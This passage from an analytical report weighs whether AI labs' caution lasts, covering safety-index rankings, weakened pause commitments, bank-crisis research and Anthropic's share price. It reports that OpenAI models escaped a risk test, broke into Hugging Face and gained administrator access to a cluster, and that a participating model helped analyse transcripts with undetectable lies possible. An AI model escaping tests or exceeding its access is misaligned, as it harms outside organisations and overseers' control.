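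Classification can also hide near-misses. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) comes from a monitor that files events as "hazards" rather than incidents if they could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The distinction is sensible, but a lab that searched only the incidents would miss the near-misses, which are the more useful cases if Kim and Miner's result for banks holds for AI.

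### The terms of the outside investigation

An outside investigation can give other labs facts that the company involved might leave out. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess how its models had behaved. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked on the assessment over six days in July and August, and published a 91-page report on 26 August.

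METR said that a full investigation could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought investigators would need to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The investigation also did not cover 13 to 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. This is a serious gap for other labs, which would want to know whether agents with that much access had tried to keep it.

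The three researchers couldn't read thousands of pages of transcripts in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, to help analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but said they couldn't be confident that they would have caught any.

In the United States, a federal agency investigates air accidents. It can demand records and testimony, and airlines can't refuse to let its investigators in. The investigation of OpenAI fell well short of that standard. But as Platformer pointed out while criticising the company, no law obliged OpenAI to allow any investigation or to publish as much as it did. That is a fair defence of OpenAI, and also a good argument for a law, because the next lab may refuse to be investigated.

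METR's dependence on the labs' cooperation affected its earlier work too. In the pilot behind the May report, the companies couldn't veto what METR published, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed against redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

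OpenAI's decision to have an outside review may have helped make such reviews more normal. The day after OpenAI announced its review, Anthropic said it was discussing one with METR that would give METR all the transcripts and let it query the models involved. Those terms would meet two of METR's requests, but Anthropic did not mention staff interviews or access to training data.

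## Whether the differences between labs in caution are stable

Two groups have rated AI labs' practices several times, so outsiders can check whether the same labs appear more careful each time. Nobody can repeat the study of banks in 1998 and 2008 on AI labs, because the labs have not been through two crises with comparable losses.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies four times since December 2024. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F,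 and averaged them.

The grades depend mostly on what companies publish. Four indicators use outside tests of how the models behave, and a few concern conduct, such as how a company responded to serious incidents. For most of the rest, staff rely on documents, press reports and companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. This is a serious gap here because culture is one thing that could make a lab's caution last.

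Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views, such as whether a company answered the survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It measures openness, which helps outsiders judge how cautious a lab is but is not the same as caution. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information, for example about their training data, computing power and who uses their models. A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. On some indicators it can earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

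### Four editions of the safety index

The first three editions were the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). These are the overall scores:

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
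| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Anthropic came first every time, and the same three companies always took the top three places. The letter grades can make small changes look important. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03.

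Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of companies, *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks, and *Σd²* is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the order is the same both times, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Six companies appear in both the first and the latest edition:

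| Company | Rank in Dec 2024 | Rank in July 2026 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so

*ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77*

### How little so few companies can prove

With only six companies, a correlation as high as 0.77 could arise by chance. There are 720 ways to order six companies. Of these, 37 agree with the first ranking at least this well, and another 37 reverse it at least this strongly, so a random second ranking would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%. To meet it, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89, which means the rankings could differ by no more than two swaps between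 neighbouring companies.

The result also depends on which editions one compares:

| Comparison | Companies in both | Rank correlation | Needed to pass the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety index, Dec 2024 to July 2026 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Safety index, July 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Safety index, Dec 2025 to July 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Stanford's index, 2023 to 2025 | 6 | −0.66 | 0.89 in either direction |

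The comparison over the longest period fails the test, and the two shorter ones pass. A single company moving two places can decide the result, so the failure does not show that the order became unstable over time.

Nearly all the stability comes from the gap between the top three labs and the rest. Among the five lower companies rated in both December 2025 and July 2026, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.1. The bank result also depended on an extreme group, but in that case it was the worst performers who repeated their results. The index therefore gives some evidence of a lasting difference between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other companies, but almost none about how the others compare with each other.

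Changes in rank between editions may partly reflect which companies answered the survey. xAI answered it in December 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta did the reverse and rose from sixth to fourth. OpenAI declined to take part in the first edition and placed behind Google DeepMind. It then answered the second survey in full and moved ahead, and the Future of Life Institute listed its participation among the reasons. In the first edition, a company that didn't engage with the survey had its transparency grade lowered by one step. Answering also gives reviewers more evidence in other areas.

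The survey can't explain everything, though. Reviewers also criticised xAI because users had made sexualised images with Grok, and because the company had published no tests of whether its models could do AI research.

The overlap in reviewers may also have made the rankings look more stable than the companies' caution is. Four of the seven experts on the July 2026 panel had served on all three earlier panels. This keeps the standards consistent, but someone who has rated Anthropic best three times may give it the benefit of the doubt the fourth time.

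### Why Stanford's ranking reversed

The first edition of Stanford's transparency index, in 2023, covered ten companies. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts the best scores at only 47 to 54 out of 100. Stanford rated six companies in all three editions. Among these six, Meta fell from first place to last between 2023 and 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose from fifth to first. Anthropic and Amazon each rose two places, and Google stayed third. The squared differences in rank add up to 58, which gives a rank correlation of −0.66 between the two years.

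The order of the four frontier labs in that group reversed completely, from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic in 2023 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta in 2025. Even a complete reversal could not be statistically significant at the 5% level, because four companies have only 24 possible orders and a random ranking would match or exactly reverse the first one 8% of the time.

The transparency index changed at the same time as the companies did. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, wrote 55 new ones, and stopped giving points for vague disclosures. A company could therefore lose its place without publishing any less. Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies CRFM contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to write Anthropic's report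 themselves from public sources.

Some of the decline was real, because some companies stopped disclosing information they once had. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. If so, a company's openness can change as quickly as its priorities. Researchers could separate changes in what companies disclosed from changes in how disclosure was measured by scoring the companies' 2023 documents against the 2025 indicators.

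### A good rating just before an incident

The July 2026 edition of the safety index rated OpenAI best at risk assessment, with a C+, for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That month, OpenAI's models escaped from one of its risk tests and broke into Hugging Face.

The reviewers had noticed a related weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. A rating based on documents can easily favour a company that reveals a problem over one that has the same problem and publishes nothing.

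The four highest-ranked companies all had models that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, so a high rank doesn't guarantee secure testing. This isn't evidence that the lower-ranked companies are safer, because they publish less and may not have searched their own records.

The ratings also can't yet show whether the summer's incidents changed the labs' order. The July edition, still the newest in mid-November, used evidence only up to 3 June.

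### Promises to pause

A ranking of labs by caution can stay the same while every lab becomes less careful. One way to track the overall level of caution is to look at the labs' written commitments.

The six companies in the first edition of the safety index had all signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they pledged to write safety frameworks that set limits on unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development if they couldn't manage the risks. Two years later, the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Z.ai still hadn't published a framework.

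In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce the total risk. To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

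The last condition sets a low minimum if the rival is reckless. Suppose the strength of safeguards could be measured from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The main thing stopping it would then be its own judgement about overall risk, which outsiders would have to trust. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, so outsiders would at least know when it made one.

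In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. The new version only promises to consider a pause, depending partly on competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

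Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, included pausing development or deployment if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. Reviewers judged that later versions had in effect dropped this provision. Google DeepMind has argued, much as Anthropic has, that one company's safeguards do much less good if others in the field don't adopt them.

Meta's revised framework describes threats in more detail and now covers loss of control over AI, but reviewers found that it weakened the company's commitment to pausing. They noted that it narrowed the range of risks covered, did not disclose its thresholds and gave the board no power over decisions to release a model.

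xAI has also published and updated a framework. The reviewers' complaint was that nobody at the company has defined authority to act on it, and no procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A lab in that position has little to weaken, because its thresholds were never binding.

The critics object mainly to the combined effect of several labs adopting such exceptions. One reviewer described the shared position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every lab may relax its rules once a rival does, the least careful company can release the others from their promises. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now planned to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. The frameworks don't go that far. OpenAI's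 exception, for example, still requires safeguards.

Whether the labs' argument is right depends on what rivals would do during a pause. If they would catch up quickly with worse safeguards, a leading lab's pause could leave the public no safer. But if the pause would encourage others to slow down, or give governments time to act, it could help a great deal. Managers in a race also risk wishful thinking, because they can nearly always find a rival who seems less careful.

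The labs have moved from promising to pause alone towards supporting a joint pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at once on terms that others can verify. None of the companies has committed to go first, and their proposals don't define what would start or end the pause.

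### Better grades for weaker promises

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose despite its retreat, from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B− in July 2026, although one reviewer said Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade rose from D+ to C−, Google DeepMind's fell slightly, and OpenAI's stayed the same.

The grades cover much more than pausing. Reviewers credited Anthropic with clear definitions, detailed threat models, outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer responsible for the policy. The 2024 edition had a separate indicator for "conditional pauses", but later editions used four broader indicators, so a company could gain more from better documents than it lost by dropping a promise to pause. The pause clauses themselves are therefore better evidence than the grades of whether labs are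 becoming more willing to stop.

A lab can also be more cautious than its written promises require. After Anthropic removed its commitment in February, it held back training several times that year, including a delay in November that no incident had prompted. Perhaps the company's caution never depended on the promise. But Anthropic chose to pause when it could tolerate the delay, and a binding commitment is most useful when a company would rather not stop.

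### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change to its pause commitments. The signatories included safety researchers, people who want AI to develop faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

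Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed. His institute's index had ranked Anthropic first in all four editions, but the index compares Anthropic with other labs, whereas the signatories were judging it against what they think safety requires. Even on the index, Anthropic has never scored above a C+ overall, and in July 2026 it got a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

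Anthropic defends its February decision by comparing itself with rivals. This defence works only if having the most careful lab at the frontier makes the whole race safer. The signatories could answer that Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race, and that its reputation makes racing look more responsible than it is. The ratings can't settle this, because they measure differences between labs, not what would happen if one of them left.

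### Why the order might last

The simplest explanation for the stable top three is that companies keep their founders' aims. Founders influenced how much risk young banks took. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and presented their company from the start as focused on safety, and it has led every edition of the safety index. But founding arrangements can change, as they did at OpenAI. In 2024, reviewers praised OpenAI's initial governance structure, whereas they praised Anthropic's current one.

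A company's customers may also affect how open it is. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers or to both, perhaps because business customers insist on knowing what they are buying. But the type of customer alone doesn't determine openness. AI21 Labs, which focuses on business customers, went from 25 points to 66 in two years, and Amazon, which Stanford puts in the same group, scored only about average in 2025.

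Hiring could make differences between labs last longer. A researcher who worries about AI risk will probably prefer a lab with a good reputation for safety, and will then help it keep that reputation. At xAI, by contrast, reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Neither index tracks who joins or leaves each lab, so nobody has tested this explanation properly.

The top three may also simply be better at producing documents. They have spent years building teams that write reports on their models, which raises their scores on both indexes. A small lab could be cautious in practice and still score badly because nobody there has time to write reports.

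### Why the level might change for everyone

Competition is the most likely reason for the weaker promises. Four labs with different founders, leaders and sources of revenue all weakened theirs, and several cited their rivals. Labs also moved together on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. A lab's lasting character can't easily explain changes that so many labs made together.

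New leaders could explain changes at a single company. Meta is the obvious candidate because it rose in the safety index after reorganising its AI work in 2025. But it also started answering the survey and faced new legal deadlines, so the effect of the reorganisation is impossible to isolate.

New laws seem to have affected what the labs write down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States. If laws require more documentation while competition discourages labs from promising a pause, labs will tend to produce longer frameworks with weaker pause clauses, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable one in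 its place.

A law that set the same conditions for pausing at every lab would also help to show which explanation is right, because it would remove the main reason the labs have given for weakening their promises. Labs that weakened them only because of their rivals should then support the law and accept strict conditions, while a lab that kept asking for exceptions probably had other reasons.

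## Whether investors and customers reward or punish restraint

Labs say competition is why they have weakened their promises to pause. Managers face that competition mainly through investors, customers and staff, who can take their money or their work to a rival. Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI's managers still remember July 2026 clearly and want to keep using roughly 20% extra computing power for monitoring. They can do so only while the people who pay for it accept the cost. The monitoring will be easy to keep if investors value the company more highly for its caution, but every new chief executive will have a reason to drop it if investors value the company less.

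### Shareholders who wanted risky banks

After 2008, many politicians blamed bankers' pay for the crisis. On this view, executives had too much power over their boards, paid themselves well and gambled with shareholders' money. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday’s Heroes*, argued that shareholders may have wanted the risk and paid managers extra to live with it. In their model, a manager's total pay is

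*pay = outside offer + cost of effort + ½ × γ × s² × σ²*

- *Outside offer* is what the manager could get elsewhere.
- *Cost of effort* is what it takes to make the manager work hard.
- *γ* is how much the manager dislikes risk.
- *s* is the share of the firm that the manager owns.
- *σ²* is the variance of the firm's value, a measure of how widely it swings.

If firm B's value swings twice as widely as firm A's, the last term is four times as large. A manager who needs an extra $1 million to accept the swings at A will need an extra $4 million at B for the same stake. High pay and high risk then occur together even if the pay did not cause the risk.

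Cheng and colleagues tested this on American banks, brokers and insurers from 1992 to 2008. They averaged the pay of each firm's top five executives and adjusted it for the firm's size and line of business. Firms whose shares had earlier moved more strongly with the market paid their top executives more. A firm one standard deviation higher on that measure paid about 0.27 standard deviations more, or roughly 18%. The researchers also sorted firms into five pay groups, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Bear Stearns averaged 4.9 and Lehman Brothers 4.3, compared with 2.2 for JPMorgan Chase and 1.8 for Bank of America.

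Two further results suggest that shareholders knew what they were buying. Pay and risk were no higher at firms whose rules protected managers from shareholders, although one would expect them to be higher if managers had been acting against shareholders' wishes. Big institutional investors, such as mutual funds, also held more of the risky, high-paying firms. *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, an article from Cheng's business school, Tuck, asks whether the bosses were "nothing more than highly paid servants" of the shareholders.

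The institutions may simply have been attracted by profits, though, since the riskier firms also earned more on their assets. Owning a risky bank's shares does not prove that a fund manager asked the bank to take more risk or understood how much it was taking.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how risky 260 of the firms were in their first year on the stock market. Firms that started out risky tended to stay risky, with a correlation of 0.36 between a firm's market sensitivity in that year and its sensitivity later. This fits the business model hypothesis. It gives some reason to watch how a newly listed lab behaves in its first year, although the correlation is modest and the sample included no AI companies.

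### Executives who thought like shareholders

Reformers often propose paying executives in shares, so that they lose money when the owners do. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, checked whether this had protected banks. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse. In an earlier version with the same title, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) found this evidence in both share returns and return on equity. Banks did not do worse when their chief executives had more stock options or received more of their pay in cash bonuses.

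The chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. So they probably hadn't seen the danger coming. They seem to have taken risks that they and their shareholders both expected to pay off.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) objected that people were exaggerating these losses. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion through cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took out about $1 billion. This was more than their holdings had been worth at the start, so they came out ahead over the period despite their losses. The opposing view, which Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the managerial incentives hypothesis, is that pay programmes led banks to take excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

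Paying a lab's staff in shares encourages caution only if shareholders value caution. Similarly, making bank executives hold their shares for longer could make a bank safer if they were exploiting shareholders, but it would tie them more closely to what shareholders want, even if that is more risk.

### How investors can reward risk for years

Investors may also misjudge risk because fast growth looks like success. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, who also ran the 1998 study, ranked American banks between 1973 and 2014 by their loan growth over three years. Over the next three years, the shares of the fastest-growing quarter did significantly worse than those of the slowest-growing quarter. The fast growers also became less profitable and set aside more money for bad loans. The researchers concluded that banks, analysts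 and investors had all been too optimistic about loans made during the boom.

Investors can earn more from a risky firm for years before a crisis reverses the result. In an invented example, a careful bank returns 8% a year and a risky one 12%. After seven good years, $100 invested in the careful bank has grown to $171, and $100 in the risky one to $221. In the eighth year, a crisis takes 20% of the careful bank's value and 60% of the risky bank's, leaving the investments worth $137 and $88.

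Over the full eight years the careful bank was the better investment, but an investor who sold at the end of the seventh year would have done better with the risky one. A fund manager who chose the careful bank would have trailed her rivals for seven years in a row, and her clients might have left before the crisis. A bank's own managers face the same problem if shareholders judge them annually.

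If investors underestimated the risk of the fast-growing banks' loans, better information could have changed their minds, but it wouldn't have swayed shareholders who understood the risk and wanted it. Disclosing AI incidents may likewise make investors more cautious if they think the incidents will eventually damage the lab. It will have less effect if they expect most of the harm to fall on others, as it did in July.

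### What an event study measures

Economists can estimate how investors reacted to a piece of news with an *event study*, a method that compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return one would expect from the market's movement:

*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

The researcher first finds the day on which the news became public. She then uses perhaps the previous 120 trading days to estimate the share's beta, *b*, and its average daily return when the market doesn't move, *a*. The abnormal return is the share's return on the day of the news minus the return that *a* and *b* predict from the market's movement that day. She divides this by the typical size of the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance.

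Alphabet, which owns Google, provides a well-known example. On 8 February 2023 its shares fell about 7.7% after reporters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 1.7% that day. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.1, then

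*abnormal return = −7.7 − (1.1 × −1.7) ≈ −5.8%*

If Alphabet's abnormal returns were usually about 1.5 points in either direction, a return of −5.8 points would be nearly four times the usual size. Investors clearly reacted to something that day, and the fall removed about $100 billion from the company's market value.

Investors' reaction to Google's mistake doesn't show that they reward restraint, because Google had not held anything back. It had shown a product that got a fact wrong, the day after Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind. A Google manager could have concluded that the company should check its advertisements more carefully, or that it should have released a chatbot sooner, a lesson that would have made Google less cautious.

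### Which labs have a share price

Until November 2026, nobody could run an event study on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed shares. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, at $83 a share and expected trading to begin on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The IPO raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

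| Lab | Status in early December 2026 | How outsiders can gauge investors' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Share price since then, funding rounds before |
| OpenAI | Not listed, with its IPO put off until at least 2027 | Funding rounds and the timing of the IPO |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet's share price, though it also reflects search, advertising and other businesses |

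Anthropic's listing gives shareholders a new way to put pressure on managers without voting against them. If shareholders sell, the share price falls, staff who own shares become poorer, and the company has to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same amount of money. To raise $20 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 189 million new shares at $106 each, or about 241 million at $83.

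Anthropic will probably need more money. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of press reports, puts the company's future spending commitments at about $900 billion, most of it for computing. Anthropic expected to spend about $70 billion in the coming year, or roughly $8 billion in six weeks. A six-week training delay would not waste all of that, because Anthropic could use the chips for other work, but it would have to pay its bills whether or not it had a new model.

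Anthropic told prospective investors in its prospectus that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors still bought the shares, so they were willing to own a company that disclosed this, but the offering doesn't show whether they would have paid more for a less careful one.

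### The day Anthropic announced a delay

Investors seem to have rewarded restraint when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and ended the day up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*).

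Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days before the announcement, too few to estimate *a* and *b*. Setting *a* to zero and trying different comparisons gives quite different answers:

| Expected return based on | Expected | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, with *b* = 1 | 1.45% | 14.4 points |
| Nasdaq Composite, with *b* = 2 | 2.9% | 13.0 points |
| Alphabet's return that day | 7.35% | 8.5 points |

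Alphabet's shares rose after a broker, Jefferies, praised one of its Gemini models. If that also made investors more optimistic about frontier labs generally, some of Anthropic's gain was unrelated to its delay. But the news was mostly about Alphabet, so subtracting Alphabet's gain from Anthropic's would probably understate the effect of the delay.

Even 14.4 points is less impressive for a share this volatile. In the days after Anthropic's listing, its shares' returns had repeatedly differed from the market's by roughly 8 points. Dividing 14.4 by 8 gives 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. The figure of 8 is a guess from a handful of days, and a proper estimate needs months of trading. The shares were also climbing fast before the announcement, with a gain of more than 10% in the previous session, according to a CNBC report in AiSeek's digest.

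Other news could also explain the rise. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break strong encryption. According to the New York Post, cited in the same digest, investors were expecting an announcement. If they believed the rumour, they may have bought shares because of this new capability. An analyst, Dan Ives, also published an optimistic note that Monday and forecast a price of $120 by the end of the year.

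The delay may not have been much of a surprise either. The prospectus had already mentioned a pre-training delay of more than a month. If this was the same delay, investors had known the main fact for almost two weeks. An event study measures only their reaction to new information.

If the announcement did cause most of the rise, investors could have liked the caution itself. They could also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, after a report the previous week that many staff thought the strongest models were unsafe to release. Or they could have taken the need for tighter security as a sign that the next model was exceptionally powerful. Only the first reaction would make it easier for Anthropic to pause for longer next time. The price on the day of the announcement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A second delay, lasting several months and not preceded by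 rumours, would be a better test.

### Why the November sell-off says little

Anthropic went public during a steep fall in technology shares. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) attributes November's swings mainly to AI companies. Investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the money spent on it, high interest rates had made data centres more expensive to build, and the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made tougher rules more likely. At its lowest, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 11% below its record.

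Anthropic's first days fit no simple story about safety:

| Day in November | Anthropic's shares | Comparison | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Closed 17% above the offer price | Nasdaq Composite down 2.3% | First day of trading |
| 20 | Down more than 11% | Nasdaq Composite down more than 3% | The technology sell-off continues |
| 23 | Down | Nasdaq 100 up 5.8% | Shares in AI infrastructure surge |
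| 24 | Down 9% in the morning | CoreWeave and Nebius down 8% | Axios reports on staff fears about unreleased models |

The figures for the first two days come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). Moadel (2026) suggested ordinary financial reasons for the fall on 23 November in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, such as the company's governance and the number of shares that could come onto the market.

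The closest thing to a test is the morning of 24 November. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) summarised an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest models could be safely released. For investors, the main danger was that labs would hold models back. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) pointed out that unreleased models earn nothing and that AI infrastructure shares were priced on the assumption that releases would stay on schedule. It added that investors had until then paid little attention to safety worries.

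Anthropic's shares fell 9% that morning, but CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8%, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026). Measured against those two companies, Anthropic's abnormal return was about −1 percentage point, so the report may have barely affected its share price.

But this comparison may hide the effect. If labs release fewer models, they may rent fewer chips, and CoreWeave and Nebius would earn less. The Axios report could therefore have pushed down all three companies' shares, and subtracting the other two companies' fall from Anthropic's would remove the reaction a researcher wants to measure. Measured against the Nasdaq 100, which fell about 1.6% that day, Anthropic's abnormal return was below −7 points. However, that figure also reflects investors' other worries about AI companies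 that morning, including a new rival backed by Nvidia.

Investors' behaviour on 24 November is not good evidence that they punish restraint, nor is their behaviour on 30 November good evidence that they reward it. The sell-off had begun before Anthropic was listed, and the reasons most often given for it were profits, interest rates and politics.

### The Pentagon dispute

Before November, the best financial evidence about Anthropic came from funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to a small group of investors and agrees with them on a value for the whole company. Rounds happen months apart and take weeks to negotiate, so a dozen events may influence one price. They also leave out investors who disliked the company too much to take part, which is a form of survivorship bias.

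In February 2026, Anthropic completed a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. Its next major round, announced on 28 May (Anthropic, 2026), raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Between the two rounds, the company lost its government business over a safety-related refusal and withheld its strongest model from the public.

Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. In August a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation against the company for exercising free speech and permanently blocked the order. A second case was still pending in mid-September.

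Anthropic gave up little revenue directly. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The label could have cost Anthropic much more by forcing defence contractors to stop using its models as well. But a contractor that left for this reason would have been obeying the government, so its departure wouldn't have shown that it disliked Anthropic's caution.

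Consumers seemed to approve. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and some users publicly deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. This is evidence that some customers switched on principle. But Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, which may explain some of the downloads, and people who installed the free app in protest may never pay for it.

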